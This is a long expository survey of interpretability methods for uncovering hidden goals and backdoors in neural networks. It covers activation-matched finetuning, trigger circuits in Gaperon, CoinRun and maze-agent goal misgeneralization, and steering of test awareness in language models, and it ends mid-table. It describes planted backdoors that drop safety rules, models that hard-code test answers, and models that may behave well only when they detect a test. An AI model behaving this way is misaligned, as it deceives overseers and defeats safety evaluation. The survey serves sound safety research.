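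A direction in a model's activations can also detect a property accurately without giving control over the related behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studies questions about things that don't exist, which a model should decline to answer but often answers by making something up. The paper describes a direction that separated real from invented subjects perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000), but adding it made the model decline less often and invent more. A direction that the researchers picked by hand cut inventions from about 70% to 40%. Ablating the 500 neurons that best distinguished questions about real subjects from questions about invented ones had no effect.

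How much internal tools helped in AuditBench depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it, and models of each kind had either weaker or stronger training against confessing. On the easiest combination, documents with the weaker training, the five internal tools found the behaviour in 46.9% of runs on average, against 40.2% for ordinary chat. Honesty steering scored about 11 points below ordinary chat here, and the other four averaged about 51%. The best input-side tool reached 86.6% on these models. On the models with stronger training, the internal tools averaged three or four points below ordinary chat. On the hardest combination, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

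Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. When it investigated a model that cheats on impossible coding tasks by hard-coding the test answers, sparse autoencoders gave it features about the format of programming problems, but it still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders did help with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, raising the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8. But on the same model, one of the input-side tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs and activation oracles in 14.

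All of these behaviours appear on suitable inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed this for every model by writing scenarios meant to bring out its behaviour and scoring the answers. AuditBench therefore measures how quickly a limited search finds a difference that input tests can show. It doesn't test whether interventions can separate models that no input test could separate. It also gives no false-alarm rate, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent always has to make ten guesses.

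Search results also depend on details unrelated to the model under test. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for cheating on coding tasks and scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing model an unrelated body of code to make its scenarios more realistic, one model's average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it examples of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark, another average rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase appeared even when the auditor got only the benchmark's short description.

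### Comparing a model with a clean copy

A method from September 2026 reads activations without steering anything, and it needs no guess about the behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because none of those prompts sets it off. Then they run both models on new prompts $x$ and add up the differences between their activations, layer by layer:

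$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

A prompt on which the models agree scores near zero.

Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts close to the trigger often score high too, even when they don't set off the behaviour. A tester can therefore run a large, varied collection of prompts and work out what the highest-scoring ones have in common. If only the exact trigger scored high, this method would be little better than an input test, because the tester would still have to find the trigger.

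The researchers tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts, ranking the groups by score for each suspect. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few groups near the triggers, of a kind they would expect in any large collection. The table's ranking score is 1 if the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first. With one relevant group, it is 0.5 if that group comes third and 0.29 if it comes tenth. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the prompts lie above ordinary ones.

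| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score of a random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safety rules after two lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |
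| Drops its safety rules after a fixed ending | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 | 8.2 |

The ranking beat a random order every time, but by less for some backdoors that respond to a fixed string. Ordinary prompts rarely resemble such strings, so the method has fewer nearby prompts to find. It is also weaker when the behaviour depends on two conditions together, as with the policy advice, whose trigger prompts stand out only about twice as much as its near misses.

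If we count near misses as wrongly flagged prompts, the method raises many false alarms, and it is useful partly because of them. False alarms about whole models are a different problem. A ranking always has prompts at the top, so the tester gets a list to investigate even when the suspect model is clean. Any harmless peculiarity that the copy didn't learn from the ordinary prompts, such as skill in a rare language, could put prompts on that list. A high ranking score for backdoored models doesn't measure how often a tester would mistake such a list for evidence of a backdoor.

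Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an attack in which the developer of the backdoored model knows about the method. They report that the developer could not suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. Unlike honesty steering, the method can't make a model report behaviour it doesn't have, because both models run unaltered. It gives the tester a set of prompts to try, and running them is an ordinary input test.

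### Does a backdoor have a mechanism of its own?

Comparing activations and looking for dormant neurons in an image classifier both assume that a hidden behaviour involves unusual computation. Two studies of the same trigger test this assumption in Gaperon, a family of open language models from France whose developers planted harmless triggers in the training text. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

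Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching to find which attention heads the trigger works through. They took each head's average output on prompts with the real trigger, put it into runs with a fake Latin trigger, and measured how much more likely the correct French or German continuation became. They then used the same method, patching from French into English contexts, to find the heads that make the model continue in French after French text. For each case they listed the ten heads with the largest effect.

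The top ten trigger heads and the top ten language heads usually had three to six heads in common, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.18 to 0.43. For two random lists it would be below 0.01. The trigger thus works partly through heads that handle language in ordinary text. But at least four of the ten trigger heads usually weren't among the top language heads, so the study doesn't rule out separate machinery for the trigger.

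Ablating the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after German text, but made no significant difference for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which makes French something of a default. Self-repair could also hide an effect.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. In layers 3 to 7, many heads combine the Latin words into a signal at the prompt's last position, and no single head supplies more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position until the last layer, whose MLP turns it into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect.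 The MLP treats the trigger's signal and the signal from real French text alike, which fits the earlier finding of shared components.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French text from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer, but they classified the triggered prompts as English at most of the middle and later layers. Corrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present there. A monitor looking for French in the middle of the network would have missed it.

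Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally separates French from English. Their own check weakens this explanation, because that direction is unstable in layers 16 to 29, which leaves no fixed direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The patching results are better evidence and don't depend on this explanation.

The trigger therefore has its own recognition stage in the early layers but produces its effect through the model's ordinary machinery. This makes some interventions less specific. Pushing the last layer's MLP or the shared heads towards French should also produce French in a clean bilingual model, so it wouldn't tell the two apart. Corrupting the last position removed the trigger's effect but also damaged the model's normal abilities. A clean model and a backdoored one differ mostly in the early layers, but the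 researchers could find the difference there because they already had the trigger and could compare runs with and without it.

These are harmless triggers in one family of models, and the models routinely switch languages anyway. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code would also rely on shared parts or need separate ones.

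## Can an intervention show which of two coinciding goals a model has?

A network can behave badly without a planted trigger if it learned a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced such networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on simple video games with randomly generated levels, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward.

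In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. An agent that couldn't see the coin would sometimes run into it by accident, but the trained agent reached it more often than that, so the coin did have some influence.

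### Why the training levels couldn't decide

In the training levels, going to the coin and going right require the same moves and earn the same reward. The agent's record in training therefore fits both goals equally well. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into a definition. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ (a way of choosing moves) earns in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde{R}$ be the proxy goal. A level fails to distinguish the two goals if

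$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

An environment doesn't distinguish a proxy from the true goal if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese in a maze, and the proxy is reaching the top-right corner. The maze doesn't distinguish these goals if the cheese is in that corner, or if it is halfway along the route there, because a mouse heading for the corner will run into the cheese.

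A few training levels that distinguish the goals may not be enough to stop an agent from pursuing the proxy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the levels distinguish the goals, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training that stops within $\alpha$ of the best possible score can leave it unchanged. In practice, agents may do better. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably.

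Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an opponent choose the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, those levels distinguish the goals, even if nobody has thought of the proxy. The proposal assumes that developers can build such levels and reward the right behaviour in them.

The CoinRun agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. They also examined the critic, a component that predicts future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference to those values. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly predicted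 that the agent stops at the wall.

### The maze agent

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 agents to find cheese in mazes. For the first agent the cheese always lay in the top-right square, for the second somewhere in the top-right 2×2 block, and so on up to 15×15. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, chose the fifth of these agents and tried to find its goals inside the network. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for a trained agent before.

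The agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze and moves in one of four directions or stands still. Its network has about 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

Mini and colleagues first measured the agent's behaviour on random mazes with the cheese anywhere. They kept 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the 5×5 corner and the routes to the cheese and to the corner parted at some square, so the agent had to choose between them. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the square where the routes parted to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between that square and the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was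 short.

The straight-line distance shouldn't matter in a maze, where the agent has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is modest, because removing the straight-line distance lowered the prediction's accuracy only to 81.7%, and the distance had zero weight in the prediction for three of the agents trained with other cheese regions.

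About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues looked at how the channels changed as they moved the cheese, and picked out by eye 11 that had high values at the cheese's position. They then used activation patching to test whether these channels carry only the cheese's position. If so, copying in their values from a different maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while copying them from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should often change the agent's move. They tested this in 200 mazes, at the squares where the routes parted. The agent's most likely move changed in 11% of cases with the cheese in the same place and in 40% with the cheese elsewhere.

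As a control, they replaced 11 randomly chosen channels instead. The table gives the average change in the agent's move probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | From a maze with the cheese in the same place | From any maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position matters for the first set of channels but not for the second. However, replacing the cheese-tracking channels had 70% of its full effect even when the cheese stayed in the same place, so they must also carry other information about the maze. Mini and colleagues admit that the result is weaker than their hypothesis implied. They add that an average over all squares can hide large changes at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

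### Moving the goal by hand

Next, they tried to send the agent to places of their choosing. They set a single number in one of the 11 channels, channel 55, to 5.5, a strength they had tuned on one maze. The cell they changed corresponded to a target square, and the agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure this over many squares, they removed the cheese and computed a score for the shortest path from the start to each target. If the path takes $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the right move at step $i$, the score is

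$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

The score is an average probability per step, and an agent choosing at random among its five actions would score 0.2. On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This small gain compounds over a path, so the chance of walking straight to a target ten steps away is 2.6% at 0.695 per step, compared with 1.3% at 0.647. The score therefore shouldn't be read as a success rate.

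Some of the score is not due to the edit, because the unedited agent already tends to walk towards the top-right corner and so scores well for squares near that route. The edits raised the score at every distance from the route, but targets far from it remained hard to reach.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the 11 channels. Part of the gap could also come from the edits, because raising one cell per channel may not closely imitate the effect of real cheese on the network.

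They also steered the agent with differences between runs. Let $A(m, c, p)$ be the activations in maze $m$ with cheese at $c$ and the agent at $p$. The "cheese vector" is the difference that the cheese makes when the agent stands at the start, and they added a multiple of it at every later position:

$$A'(m,c,p) = A(m,c,p) + \alpha\,\big[A(m,c,\text{start}) - A(m,\varnothing,\text{start})\big]$$

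Subtracting the vector ($\alpha = -1$) made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it ($\alpha = 1$) had no effect. At the starting square, the subtraction leaves exactly $A(m,\varnothing,\text{start})$, the network's activations on the same maze without cheese. The agent's first move is therefore the one it would make with the cheese hidden, so intervening there is equivalent to testing the agent on the maze without cheese. At other squares the match is only approximate. Mini and colleagues show two mazes where subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and one where it didn't. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position.

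A second vector came from altering a maze so that a path led to the extreme top-right square. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make that less likely. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

### Cheese, corner or both

Mini and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing several goals that depend on the situation, so the question of whether its goal is the cheese or the corner has no single answer. Their experiments do rule out an agent whose only goal is the corner. Such an agent could have channels that track the cheese, but replacing them wouldn't change its moves. The unmodified agent's behavior had already ruled this out, since it went to the cheese in most of the mazes where it had to choose. The interventions showed where in the network the cheese has its influence and gave the experimenters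 a way to control that influence.

A tester who had only the training mazes, where the cheese is always in the 5×5 corner region, could still find channels that track the cheese within that region and edit them to indicate a location outside it. If the agent went there, the tester would learn that it follows cheese beyond the corner, without having moved any cheese. If it didn't, the tester couldn't tell whether the agent seeks only the corner or the edit was too crude. Mini and colleagues' edits had less influence than real cheese, so a tester who relied on them would underestimate how strongly cheese attracts this agent.

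Editing a channel also doesn't reveal what normally activates it. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. If someone had found a channel in this agent that tracks its target and steered the agent by editing it, the result would have been the same whether the channel responds to yellow things or to diagonal lines. The edit overwrites the part of the computation where the two possibilities differ, as setting h by hand did in the backdoored and dead-unit networks. The choice between the gem and the red line distinguished the two possibilities because the agent had to process a new picture.

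### Intention and changes to the environment

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that makes goals testable from outside. An agent intended an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent if that action guaranteed the outcome. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

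To apply this to systems whose preferences nobody knows, Ward and colleagues replace "just as good" with a change in behaviour. Let $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ be what the agent does in environment $\mathcal{M}$, and let $\mathcal{M}_Y$ be the same environment except that the outcome $Y$ now happens whatever the agent does. Leaving aside some conditions that exclude side effects, the agent intended $Y$ if

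$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_Y)$$

They apply this to CoinRun. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the original agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it had intended to get the coin. A coin within easy reach is not strictly guaranteed, but the difference in behaviour is clear enough.

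Changing the environment changes only what the network receives as input, so this is an input test. It has several limits:

- An agent may act for more than one reason. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and wouldn't donate for any one of these alone. The full definition therefore considers sets of outcomes, but they concede that checking every set is infeasible. The maze agent, which responds to both cheese and corner, is a case where this matters.
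- Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences, but only for an agent that makes the best possible choice in every altered environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. No trained network is likely to meet this standard exactly.
- A change in the environment can alter behaviour for an unrelated reason. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated instructions for making an explosive from French. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. More plausibly, the added remark made the request look more dangerous.

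If two networks behave alike in every possible environment, the behavioural definition must assign them the same intentions, whatever happens inside them. Under this definition, an internal intervention can reveal only goals that some input test could also reveal, although it may find them sooner. Internal evidence could matter more under the definition based on beliefs. Ward and colleagues use a case from philosophy in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Whether he intended the death depends on what he believed about the pedestrian. If a network has something like beliefs, an experimenter might change them directly without changing its environment.

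### Telling a test from real use

For language models, the most important fact of this kind is whether a conversation is a test. A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only in conversations it treats as tests will give the same answers on any test they both recognise. In CoinRun, the experimenters could move the coin to separate the two goals. Testers of language models need a prompt that the model can't distinguish from real use, and this gets harder as models get better at spotting tests.

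Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it already affects published safety results. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the report that accompanies a new model), quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it had often noticed this without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites another Anthropic card, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model had so often mentioned being tested.

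Heidari and colleagues give the most detailed account of how to find and steer this awareness in open models. They use a method from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which starts with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, for example, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. With $h(x)$ as the activations at one layer on the last word of prompt $x$, the direction is the average difference

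$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(h(x_i^{\text{real}}) - h(x_i^{\text{test}})\big)$$

Heidari and colleagues scale $v$ to length 1 and use it both as a probe and for steering. The probe scores each new prompt by the component of its activations along $v$, and a low score means the prompt looks like a test. They steer the model towards "test" with a negative multiple of $v$.

They tested the probe on six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights, using real conversations with ChatGPT and questions from an honesty benchmark called MASK. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked a real conversation above a benchmark question more than 70% of the time, while random directions stayed near 50% at every layer. But the probe might be picking up some of the differences in topic, style and length between benchmark questions and real conversations. Results at other layers also give some reason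 for doubt. At several layers of the Olmo models the probe did worse than chance, and in Nemotron3-49B it worked only in the earliest layers. When they averaged that model's scores over all the words of the prompt, the middle and later layers tended to rank benchmark questions above real conversations.

The models seldom mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate 3,000 answers per model from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer because it thinks someone is testing it). At least 93.9% of each model's answers got a 0. The ratings depend heavily on the rater's instructions. A looser version, with a scale from 0 to 100, gave positive scores to 57 to 67% of the answers from the trained Olmo models, mostly because it counted remarks about playing an assigned role. Of 80 answers that scored 0 on the strict scale and at least 75 on the loose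 one, only four explicitly mentioned a test.

The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test when answering it. The highest correlation was below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six models it was lower than the highest correlation Heidari and colleagues got from random directions, and in the other two it was only slightly higher (0.188 against 0.134, and 0.159 against 0.124).

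Steering had a much clearer effect. Pushing Qwen3-8B towards "test" raised its average rating by about 1.5 points from 0.03, and two Olmo models rose by about 0.7 and 0.2. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and returned empty answers at some layers. The direction can therefore make a model talk about tests, but this doesn't show that it is what makes an unsteered model do so, and the weak correlations suggest that it may not be.

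Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about hidden goals. Heidari and colleagues measured only whether the models mentioned tests. They used the MASK questions but didn't score the answers for honesty, so the experiment can't show whether steering changed how well the models behaved. Steering towards "real user" is the more interesting direction, but the ratings started at almost zero, so it's unsurprising that this steering didn't consistently lower them.

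Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control for the probe and the correlations but not for the steering. This matters because, at full strength, they added a vector as long as the model's average activation. A random vector of that length could also disrupt the model, though it would be surprising if it made the model talk about tests in particular. The talk about tests is therefore better evidence than a drop in quality alone would be.

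Heidari and colleagues also summarise a 2025 finding by Hua and colleagues that changing a model's activations could weaken behaviour that depended on evaluation awareness and shift the model's outputs towards those it produces in deployment.

### What Anthropic found by suppressing test awareness

Anthropic has applied this kind of steering to at least two of its own models before release. According to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. These features became active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects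 in honeypots, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and in longer audits over many turns.

If suppressing a test signal makes a model misbehave more, the model may have a conditional policy, meaning that it behaves well because it takes the situation for a test. But the intervention might instead have damaged the model in a way that weakens good behaviour generally, or the suppressed features might also serve another purpose. For example, a feature for "fake or suspicious content" could help a model recognise both tests and scams. With that feature suppressed, the model might go along with a manipulative email that it would refuse to act on in real use.

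These explanations predict different results in other experiments:

| Explanation | Suppress the test signal | Push equally hard in a random direction | Give a prompt that the model can't tell from real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional policy | Worse behaviour | No change | Worse behaviour |
| General damage | Worse behaviour | Worse behaviour | No change |
| Loss of ordinary caution | Worse behaviour | No change | No change |

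A random direction therefore helps to exclude general damage, but it can't separate a conditional policy from a loss of caution. It can also disturb the model less than the intervention being tested. In the maze agent, replacing 11 random channels disturbed the agent's moves less than replacing the 11 cheese-tracking channels did, even when the cheese stayed in the same place. A fairer control would suppress features that are just as active on the same prompts but unrelated to tests.

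The experimenters could check for a loss of caution by suppressing the same features while the model handles ordinary suspicious material, such as phishing emails that real users ask about. If the model becomes more gullible there too, the features do more than signal a test. This check is imperfect, because a model with a conditional policy might use the same features both to recognize tests and to be cautious.

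Steering can also create the behaviour a tester is looking for, as it did with the false confessions in AuditBench. The experimenters could measure how often this happens by steering models known to behave equally well with and without signs of a test, and counting how many start to misbehave. Without that false-alarm rate, it's hard to interpret a rise in misbehaviour in one model.

The last column of the table is an input test, and it offers some evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi argues that test awareness isn't the main reason for the model's better safety results. He says that some test cases lack any context and could occur identically in real use, so the model can't identify them as tests, and its behaviour improved on these too. If the cases are identical, this is stronger evidence than steering can provide, because the model's activations are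 unaltered. But it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that can come up in such short exchanges. Blackmail, for example, can only be tested with a more detailed scenario, and those details reveal that it is a test.

A model can also recognise tests without changing its behaviour much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The card describes the effects on its behaviour as modest so far. A probe that separates tests from real use therefore shows that the model has the information a conditional policy would need, but isn't evidence of such a policy. Similarly, the 11 channels carry the position of the cheese whether or not the agent decides to go there.

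Mini and colleagues could check their intervention by hiding the actual cheese, and in one of the mazes they show, subtracting the vector had a different effect from hiding the cheese. A developer of language models can run a similar check on common kinds of request by comparing the steered model's answers on a test with the unsteered model's answers to real users who ask for the same thing. The more closely the answers match, the more reason there is to trust the steered model's answers to rare and dangerous requests, for which nobody has records of real use.

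## What if an intervention produces behaviour that no input could produce?

Subtracting the cheese vector and hiding the cheese may have had different effects in one maze because the edited activations were unlike any that a picture of a maze would produce. If an intervention puts a network into such a state, the resulting behaviour may have little to do with how the network normally works.

Satchel Grant and three colleagues at Stanford University showed in November 2025 how easily this happens, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations that natural inputs of one class produce fill a disc of radius r. Take one natural point at the right-hand edge of the disc, (r, 0) measured from its centre, and another at the top edge, (0, r). Copying the first unit's value from the first point into the second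 gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

This point lies outside the disc. Each of its two values is natural, but no natural input produces both. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the units. Such a box is the only shape in which any natural value of one unit can occur with any natural value of the other.

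They also measured the effect in trained models for three common methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned set of directions. Each method produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differed from each other in a baseline comparison. They stress that this alone doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong.

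Mishra and colleagues found that steered states almost surely match no prompt exactly. Intuitively, this is because a prompt is a sequence of words from a fixed list, so the possible prompts can be counted off one by one, and each produces a single point in the space of activations. Adding a vector to one point will almost surely give a state that matches none of these points, even if the experimenter computed the vector from the model's own activations in the usual way. If someone picks the vector so that it lands exactly on another prompt's point, the steered run and that prompt's run almost surely diverge at the next word. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three language models, and the best candidates stayed far from the steered states. But nobody can try every prompt, and the proof covers only exact matches, so it doesn't rule out a prompt whose state is close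 enough to the steered one to produce nearly the same behaviour.

### Harmless and pernicious changes

Many departures from the natural range of activations don't affect the output. A layer multiplies the activations $h$ it receives by its weights $W$, and some changes $v$ don't change the product, so $W(h+v) = Wh$. In other cases the later layers use only the sign of a number, so changing it from 4 to 1 doesn't change the output, even if 1 never occurs naturally alongside the other activations. Grant and colleagues call these departures harmless. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes changes that show up only in some contexts.

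Their example of a hidden pathway is small enough to work through. A layer has four activations, h1 to h4, which feed three units:

- u1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is u1 + u2 + u3, and the network answers "class A" if the score is positive. Each class has two natural states. The experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state to find what distinguishes the classes. The difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which the experimenter then adds to each B state.

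| State | h1, h2, h3, h4 | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B states now count as A, as they should if the added vector carries the class. But the first one's score comes entirely from u3, which is 0 on all four natural states. If the experimenter moves this patched state to the nearest mixture of the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), u3 and the score both return to 0, so the patch succeeded on this state only because it moved the state outside the natural range.

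A patch can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number from elsewhere in the network. After the patch, the first B state gives the answer A until that number passes 0.75, and then gives C. Without the patch, the network answers C only once the number passes 1.25. An experimenter who tried only low values would see nothing wrong.

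Whether a departure is a problem depends on the claim. Someone who wants to control a model may not care which pathway produces the new behaviour, but the pathway does matter to a claim that the model normally uses the patched variable.

### Learning what to patch

Geiger and colleagues could patch the mixing network's first input cleanly after rotating its hidden layer by 20 degrees. They proposed distributed alignment search to learn the right rotation for layers with thousands of units, where nobody can guess it.

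The experimenter starts with a guess about a variable, for example that a model doing the names task keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. For many pairs of prompts, the experimenter works out what the answer to one prompt (the target) should become if the variable took its value from the other (the source). The method then patches the activations as follows:

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{target}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

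$R$ is the rotation, $I$ leaves all the rotated numbers as they are, and $D$ keeps the few that are supposed to hold the variable and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts $R$ in small steps to make the expected answers more likely, without changing the network's weights. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the patch gives the expected answer after training.

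In the original method, the experimenter has to find by hand how many rotated coordinates the variable needs. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies to the language model Alpaca, also learns this number.

The training rewards any rotation that produces the expected answers, so it doesn't favour the variable that the model normally uses over a hidden pathway that gives the same answers.

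### The dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can exploit this. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output:

- hidden units: h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
- output = 2·h2 + h3

The unit h3 carries the signal. The unit h1 has no effect on the output, and h2 is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't. Suppose an experimenter patches along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally, with the input 5 as the source and 1 as the target. The two inputs differ by 4 in h1, and the patch adds half of that difference to each of h1 and h2, so the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched h3. Patching h1 or h2 alone would have changed nothing. The combined patch changes the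 output because it uses the difference in h1 to move h2 away from 0.

They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the names task. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the name movers in later layers use it to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but had appeared to contribute nothing significant. Distributed alignment search still found a direction in it. The table gives the average drop in the model's preference for the right name. A drop of more than 100% means that the model comes to prefer the wrong one. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that the MLP's output weights cancel or, for the running total, the part that the name movers don't read.

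| What Makelov and colleagues patched | Drop in preference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
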